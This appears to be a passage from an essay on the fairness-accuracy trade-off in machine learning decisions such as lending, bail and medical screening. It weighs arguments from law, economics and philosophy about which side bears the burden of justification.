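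The analysis changes if the scores were never neutral. Suppose prejudiced recruiters underrated women, and the employer trained its model on their decisions. Those decisions were discriminatory, so a model that copies them is too. Correcting the scores then removes an advantage that men had rather than giving one to women, and the law already requires the employer to avoid discrimination.

A Dutch case shows how much legal rules can matter. The developers of the dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others, or whether this would be preferential treatment. The institute decided that it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to make a correction.

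Weerts and colleagues also think that companies can often improve predictions for a poorly served group without strict review. For example, a developer might give that group's records more weight in training, which may make the model more accurate for the group without making it less accurate for anyone else. The developer still has to check for side effects, because this reweighting can distort risk scores when outcomes differ between groups.

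Whether a score is neutral is partly a factual question, and it can't be settled from the data alone. A gap in hiring scores may come from biased records, from real differences in education that result from past discrimination, or from both. Someone who wants to correct for biased records needs outside evidence of the bias. For example, studies showing that some groups have less access to health care would support the claim that past medical spending understates their needs. Without such evidence, a developer who imposes statistical parity may overcorrect and end up taking positive action.

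In practice, much of the burden of proof can fall on whoever wants the correction. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues, whom Weerts and colleagues cite, would reverse this in fields such as employment, where discrimination is well documented. They argue that a company's failure to take any corrective measures in these fields should be enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the company would have to rebut.

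The argument about neutrality is less helpful to the lender in the earlier example, whose records are correct and whose groups repay at different rates, because the lender could not defend equal approval rates as correcting a measurement error. Weerts and colleagues propose replacing the duty to refrain from discrimination with a positive obligation to "do no harm", which might cover such cases. Under current case law, a European lender that lowered its threshold for group B would probably have to justify doing so as a preference, while one that kept a single threshold would have to justify only the resulting gap in approval rates.

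## Arguments about baselines and the burden of justification

The law can put the burden of justification on either side, so where it belongs is a question about values that legal rules alone can't settle. Those who think researchers have misplaced the burden can start from an old argument in economics that preventing a harm to one person usually harms somebody else.

### Harm in both directions

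Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, discussed a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed the doctor next door. He thought that asking how to restrain the confectioner, as most people would, obscured the choice, because "to avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A". Protecting the doctor from the noise meant producing fewer sweets, so Coase thought it sensible to find out which loss was more serious.

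The lender faces the same kind of choice. Approving 20 more people in group B would lead to 12 defaults, while rejecting them would deny loans to 8 people who would have repaid.

In another of Coase's examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, keeping the third steer costs the rancher $3. If not, the farmer would offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the rancher would give up that money by keeping it. The steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the size of the herd doesn't depend on whether the law makes the rancher pay.

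This result assumes that bargaining is free. The 8 good borrowers can't bargain with the lender because nobody knows in advance who they are, and defendants can't buy a different bail rule. Without bargaining, the existing rule tends to stay, so the starting point matters more here than in the farm example. Even with free bargaining, the law determines which neighbour ends up richer, and a dispute about fairness is largely about who gets what.

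Coase's argument also doesn't show that both sides have an equal claim. Stopping a burglar harms the burglar, but few people think the householder owes an explanation. Coase gives a good reason to count both losses, and comparing them doesn't favor either side from the start. Anyone who wants to favor one side from the start has to argue that it has the better claim.

### Whether the existing distribution is neutral

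In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), which Bernstein (2003) summarises in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, that the judges had chosen the wrong baseline, whereas lawyers often describe the decision as judicial overreach. In Sunstein's view, the judges treated the market, as shaped by the common law of property and contract, as part of nature and judged legislation against it. A limit on bakers' hours therefore looked like interference, while leaving them to the market looked neutral. But people also made the law of property and contract, so leaving things as they were was a choice too.

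The most accurate rule depends on people's choices, but it can look neutral in the same way because it seems only to follow the data, while a fairness requirement seems to interfere. Somebody chose which outcome to record and how much each mistake counts, and earlier decisions about loans or arrests helped produce the records.

Bernstein rejects Sunstein's history, arguing that the Court didn't regard the common law as natural, didn't set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and didn't abandon *Lochner* because it had noticed a mistake about baselines. In *Reply Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein conceded that his original article was not legal history, but maintained that the Court had used common law baselines to question legislation. His general point, that neutrality can't be based on the status quo, doesn't depend on what judges believed in 1905. In *The Partial Constitution*,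 he applies it to modern disputes such as affirmative action.

If this is right, nobody can defend the most accurate rule just by calling it neutral. But equal approval rates aren't neutral either, so those who want fairness to be the default need a further argument.

### The presumption of equality

Some political philosophers take equal treatment as the baseline, which they call the presumption of equality. In a 1956 essay on equality, Isaiah Berlin imagined dividing a cake among ten people and argued that only someone who cuts unequal slices has to explain why. Applied to loans, the presumption seems to require a lender that approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B to justify the difference.

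The difficulty is deciding what should be equal. To equalise the approval rates, the lender approves 20 people in group B who have a 40 percent chance of repaying, and refuses all 40 people in group A who have the same chance. Any of those 40 could also appeal to the presumption of equality. The presumption by itself doesn't favour treating the groups alike, through equal approval rates, over treating individuals with the same prospects alike, through a single threshold, or the reverse.

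The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that we should presume equal treatment only when we expect people to be alike in the ways that matter, and presume different treatment when we expect them to differ. Loan applicants differ in how likely they are to repay, so the lender can immediately give a reason for treating them differently.

A defender of equal rates can answer that some of these differences result from past injustice, which makes them a poor reason to treat the same people worse again. Cooper and Abrams call such treatment "compounding injustice", a phrase they borrow from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. The strength of this answer depends on how the difference arose and on whether a lender that may have had no part in it should pay to correct it.

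The presumption of equality therefore puts a burden on those who defend the accurate rule, but in lending that burden is light. The lender has to say that it decides by the chance of repayment and explain why that is relevant. People can still disagree about whether the reason is good enough.

### Testing for attachment to the status quo

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a more practical check in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspected that some opponents of using technology to raise human intelligence simply preferred things as they were. Their test is to ask someone who opposes a change in one direction about a change in the other. A person who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower intelligence has to explain why the present level is best. There may be a good explanation, such as the risks of changing anything, but the burden is on that person to provide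 it.

Suppose a manager at the lender opposes narrowing the gap in approval rates from 20 points to 10. Widening it to 30 would be even worse, since the lender would become both less accurate and less fair. So why is 20 the right gap? A manager who cares only about accuracy can easily answer that accuracy is highest there.

A manager who claims to care about fairness too is in more difficulty. When chances of repayment vary continuously, the first small step towards a narrower gap lowers accuracy by almost nothing, so anyone who gives fairness some weight should take it. (In the simplified example, each point costs 0.1 points of accuracy from the start, so a manager who puts a low value on fairness could consistently stay at 20.)

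The test also applies at the other end of the curve. Someone who insists on equal approval rates has to explain why a one-point gap would be unacceptable if it made the lender more accurate. They could answer that any inequality between the groups is wrong in itself. But someone who minds large gaps much more than small ones should probably accept a small gap.

Under Bostrom and Ord's test, people who say they value both accuracy and fairness therefore need to explain why they settle at the point that maximizes one of them. Many researchers who use the most accurate model as their baseline don't explain this, though they need to if they also think that model is the one to use. They don't need to if they use it only for calculations.

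### Who gains from the usual wording

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, an unedited conference draft, Cofone (2025) adds that some people benefit from misplacing the burden, though the arguments so far do not depend on this. Cofone writes that talk of a trade-off "shields decision-makers" who want to use models that reinforce disparities, or who care only about cutting costs, because it makes the result look technically inevitable.

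This is plausible, but Cofone gives no example of a company or agency that escaped a fairness requirement in this way. The draft does collect statements from outside academia. In one of them, a 2023 research call, the US defence research agency DARPA said that "some degree of fairness may be sacrificed" for the sake of accuracy. DARPA was describing the cost of accuracy, but in the words Cofone quotes it doesn't suggest that anyone should have to justify the sacrifice. Reversing the usual phrase, "the cost of fairness", may therefore not be enough to move the burden of justification.

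Cofone would move it directly. Anyone who claims that a trade-off is inevitable in a particular setting should show three things:

- The fairness criterion doesn't already include accuracy.
- The outcome that the model predicts closely tracks what the decision-maker wants to know.
- The recorded outcome isn't biased.

The second and third conditions are worth checking for any measured cost of fairness. But the third is a very heavy burden of proof. Nobody can show that arrest records are an unbiased measure of crime, so anyone who claimed a trade-off in criminal justice would lose the argument even if the trade-off were real.

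The first condition is partly mistaken. Cofone argues that criteria such as equalised odds can't conflict with accuracy because they compare groups' error rates. But error rates can be equal without being low. To equalise its error rates, the lender would have to make worse decisions about group A.

### Costs that people are glad to pay

Many researchers would say that this reads too much into the ordinary word "cost". A couple can ask what their wedding will cost without doubting the marriage, and a health ministry can publish the cost of a vaccination programme without opposing vaccines. People pay for what they value, and they need to know the price to do so sensibly. A lender that learns that equal approval rates would reduce accuracy by 2 points may consider that a small loss.

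This is a good answer to anyone who takes the phrase as a sign of hostility to fairness. It is less convincing when a paper reports only the cost. Nobody can judge a vaccination programme by its cost without knowing how much illness it prevents. In the lender's case, the benefit of fairness is that it closes a 20-point gap, and that gap is the "cost of accuracy".

A paper that reports both the 2 points and the 20 points has therefore given its readers what they need, whichever number it calls a cost. Coase's rancher loses as much by forgoing $3 as by paying it. The choice of label still changes the emphasis, because people may react more strongly to a loss than to a missed gain, as the experiments on status quo bias suggest. The complaint is much more serious when a paper reports only the lost accuracy.

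### If the trade-off is a fact about the world

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, deny that the conflict between accuracy and fairness is a "mere framing problem". If one group repays its loans more often than another, an accurate model will approve it more often, however researchers describe their goals. They accuse Cooper and Abrams of a causal fallacy, arguing that writing down an optimisation problem can't create differences that already exist in the population. They want researchers to be "more straightforward about what is being sacrificed in the name of equity".

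Poe and El Mestari are right that better wording can't remove the trade-off. The lender's records are correct, and equal approval rates still make its decisions less accurate. (Poe and El Mestari's experiment adds little, since it measures how much various fairness methods alter artificial data and doesn't report any classifier's accuracy.) But here they are replying to Cooper and Abrams's claim that fairness and accuracy may generally go together. Their reply doesn't address the claim about the burden of justification, and may even support it. If the trade-off is a fact about the world, then the most accurate rule gives up some fairness, and researchers should be as straightforward about that as about lost accuracy. Poe and El Mestari come close to agreeing when they write that admitting a trade-off doesn't mean outcomes shouldn't be equitable.

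They also accuse fairness researchers of the is-ought fallacy, drawing a conclusion about what ought to be from facts alone. In their view, researchers commit it when they call a true difference between groups "biased". Someone who says that a lender ought to use a rule because it is the most accurate one makes the same mistake, unless they add a reason why accuracy should decide.

Poe and El Mestari overstate their case when they write that decisions based on representative data would have "the same disparities" as the population. The lender's gap in approvals is twice the difference in repayment between its groups, so the lender can't use that difference to justify the whole gap.

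### When equal rates hurt everyone

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, object that a fairness constraint can harm the people it is supposed to help. Their main example is diabetes screening. A test takes time and money, so they assume that it benefits patients only if their risk of having the disease is above 1.5 percent. They use health survey data on 18,000 Americans to estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity.

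| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a risk above 1.5% | 76% | 93% |
| Threshold that equalises screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Threshold that equalises the share of diabetics missed | 0.9% | 2.5% |

If doctors screen each racial group at the same rate, an Asian patient with a 2 percent risk of diabetes misses a useful test, while a white patient with a 1.2 percent risk takes one that isn't worthwhile. Equalising the share of diabetics whom doctors fail to screen causes similar errors. Leaving race out of the risk calculation also means that nearly 14 percent of Asian patients miss a test they would benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients have one they would be better off without.

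Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish two ways of defending a constraint like this, both of which require reasons. If the constraint is a means of helping disadvantaged patients, evidence that it harms them defeats the argument for it. If it is an end in itself, its defenders can still support it, but they should acknowledge the harm and explain why the principle outweighs it.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell strongly support equality, but they make a related complaint in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness methods "level down", closing a gap by making the better-off group, or even every group, worse off. The lender would do this if it equalised its approval rates by refusing 20 people in group A who have a 90 percent chance of repaying, since nobody in group B would gain a loan. Mittelstadt and colleagues would prefer to set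 a minimum standard of performance for every group and raise those that fall below it.

These are good reasons to require a justification for a parity constraint, but they don't show that the unconstrained rule needs none. Diabetes screening is unusual because the accurate decision is also the best one for the patient. A defendant usually wants to go home whatever the risk score, and a harmless person detained because of a high score bears a loss for other people's safety. In such cases a parity constraint shifts harm between people, and whether it should do so is a real question.

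The second example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues is of this kind. They simulated a city that gives people free rides to court, because those who miss a court date may be arrested. Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. If the city spends its budget to maximize appearances, 730 more people appear, and about 30 percent of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives half of the rides to Black residents, who are half of those with court dates, the increase is 710.

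The difference is 20 appearances, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say there is no single correct choice. When they put a similar question to 144 Americans, only 19 percent chose the option with the most appearances. The survey is small, but it suggests that many people don't see the most efficient rule as the obvious starting point.

### Where mistakes injure people

The case for treating accuracy as the default is strongest in medicine, where a mistake can kill. Cofone calls the general trade-off between fairness and accuracy a myth, but he accepts that it can be real in skin cancer detection. Melanoma is more common among people with light skin, and a biopsy can reliably confirm it. A model required to flag the same share of patients in every group would either send some darker-skinned patients for needless biopsies or miss cancers in lighter-skinned ones. Few people would require a clinic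 to give a philosophical argument before choosing the more accurate model.

But accuracy has to be justified here too. Nobody notices because the justification is so easy to give: a missed cancer is a disaster, the right diagnosis is in the patient's own interest, and the labels are good.

The same reasons don't automatically carry over to other fields. In bail decisions, a mistake can injure a future victim or a harmless defendant, so the fact that mistakes injure people doesn't settle which rule to use. Even in medicine, it doesn't justify maximising plain accuracy, which counts a needless biopsy and a missed melanoma as equally bad. Accuracy also doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes, its scores understated the true risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

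Average accuracy can also hide which people a model's errors harm. A skin cancer model trained mostly on pictures of light skin might be very accurate overall and still miss many cancers on dark skin. Requiring the model to find cancers equally well in both groups would then serve the same purpose as demanding accuracy, provided the clinic met the requirement by improving the model.

### Beliefs and actions

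Hellman's work suggests that accuracy and fairness may not be rivals. Cooper and Abrams cite Hellman for the idea that accuracy concerns what one "ought to believe" and fairness what one "ought to do". Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) compares two kinds of fairness measure. One checks whether a score means the same thing for each group, which matters for what we should believe about a person. The other compares the mistakes each group suffers, which is closer to the question of how to treat people. Cooper and Abrams extend this distinction to accuracy and fairness in general.

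It fits the lender well. The lender's beliefs are the same under every rule it considers, including the belief that people in the lower band have a 40 percent chance of repaying. Approving 20 of them doesn't require it to believe anything false. The share of correct decisions falls from 75 to 73 percent, but its beliefs are as accurate as before.

The lender still suffers the extra defaults, so this doesn't remove the sacrifice. The distinction also doesn't cover every fairness method. For example, a diabetes model that leaves out race gives doctors less accurate beliefs about their patients.

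Still, it may be the best reason to think that neither side should be the baseline. Evidence that an applicant will probably default is a reason to believe it, but whether to refuse the loan also depends on how bad a default would be, how much the applicant needs the money and what the lender owes each applicant. A lender needs such reasons for any rule, including the most accurate one.

### From models to values

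Fazelpour declines to choose a side for a different reason. Fazelpour argues that society doesn't necessarily have to choose between accuracy and fairness as values just because a model can't be both as accurate and as fair as possible, although many philosophers and policymakers assume it does. A model's test scores are only indirectly related to what people care about, and label bias is one of the things that can make the two differ.

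A model may also be only one part of a decision. Suppose a doctor misses 10 cancers in 100. One model misses 8, all of which the doctor also misses. Another misses 12, all of which the doctor catches. If the clinic biopsies every patient whom either the doctor or the model flags, 8 cancers go undetected with the first model and none with the second, even though the second is less accurate on its own. The clinic would also have to count the false alarms.

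The effects can also change over time. Fazelpour cites research finding that moving towards equal representation can lower the performance of a very uniform team but raise that of a team that is already somewhat diverse. Effects can also worsen over time. If a lender approves people who can't repay, their defaults damage their credit scores, and the gap between the groups may grow.

Fazelpour shows that giving up some of a model's accuracy can ultimately serve both accuracy and fairness, but doesn't show how often this happens. Several of the examples concern models that are easier to understand, and the evidence about fairness is thinner. Fazelpour acknowledges that people still have to weigh values, but by this argument, anyone who wants to count a loss of accuracy on a test as a loss to society has to explain how the two are connected.

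This applies to the cost of accuracy too, where Cooper and Abrams's own argument creates a problem for them. They argue that strict equality between groups is a poor stand-in for fairness, because making up for past disadvantage can require unequal treatment, as in affirmative action. But if a gap in approval rates is a poor measure of unfairness, then a 20-point gap is a poor measure of the cost of accuracy. Anyone who wants researchers to report that cost has to say which differences between groups are unfair.

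### When a decision can't wait

A lender has to use some rule for tomorrow's applications before this is settled, and that rule will stay in force until somebody changes it. Coase makes a similar point about the two neighbours in his example, who can't begin to bargain until the law establishes which of them is liable. An organisation must therefore have a default, but it can choose one for a reason.

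Criminal courts presume defendants innocent because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. For similar reasons, the US Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) that liberty before trial is the norm and detention the exception. On this view, whoever wants to detain a person must justify it, whether the goal is accuracy or parity.

This default would help the invented court choose between two ways of equalising its detention rates. It could release people from group A or detain more people from group B, with the same loss of accuracy. If the court must justify detention, detaining more people is much harder to defend, since 20 of the 25 extra people detained would not have reoffended. Releasing people still needs a defence, because 20 of the 25 people released would reoffend.

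Researchers need a baseline to calculate a loss, but they can calculate the loss of accuracy from one end of the trade-off curve and the loss of fairness from the other, and report both. Unlike a court or a bank, they aren't deciding anyone's case, so they can leave the choice of baseline open.

### What justifying both sides would take

Cooper and Abrams propose that researchers treat their assumptions about values as they already treat their mathematical assumptions, by stating them and then changing them to see whether the conclusion still holds. They don't think this would be enough by itself, and suggest that computer scientists who lack the expertise work with social scientists.

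In a study of the lender, the first step would take only a few sentences. The author would report the accuracy and the gap in approval rates for the most accurate rule and for the best rule with equal approval rates. The author would also say how many good loans and defaults the second rule adds, and in which group.

The author would then have to explain why equal approval rates are a suitable test of fairness for loans, and why a default counts the same as a wrongly refused loan. As the lender example showed, changing either assumption can change the measured cost of fairness considerably, so the author should also report the cost under other assumptions.

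A theorist who proves a result about every possible classifier can't say who will be hurt, but can still state that the result is for people who have already decided to require parity, or that the paper takes no position on which end of the tradeoff curve is better. This is a modest request, although authors could easily satisfy it with a standard paragraph that readers skip.

Fazelpour gives a reason not to ask for too much precision outside research. Organisations sometimes leave a term such as "good applicant" vague so that people with different aims can work together, and requiring them to state exactly how much accuracy they would trade for fairness could break up a compromise that works. But the vagueness also means that a rejected applicant can't challenge the trade-off, because nobody has written it down.
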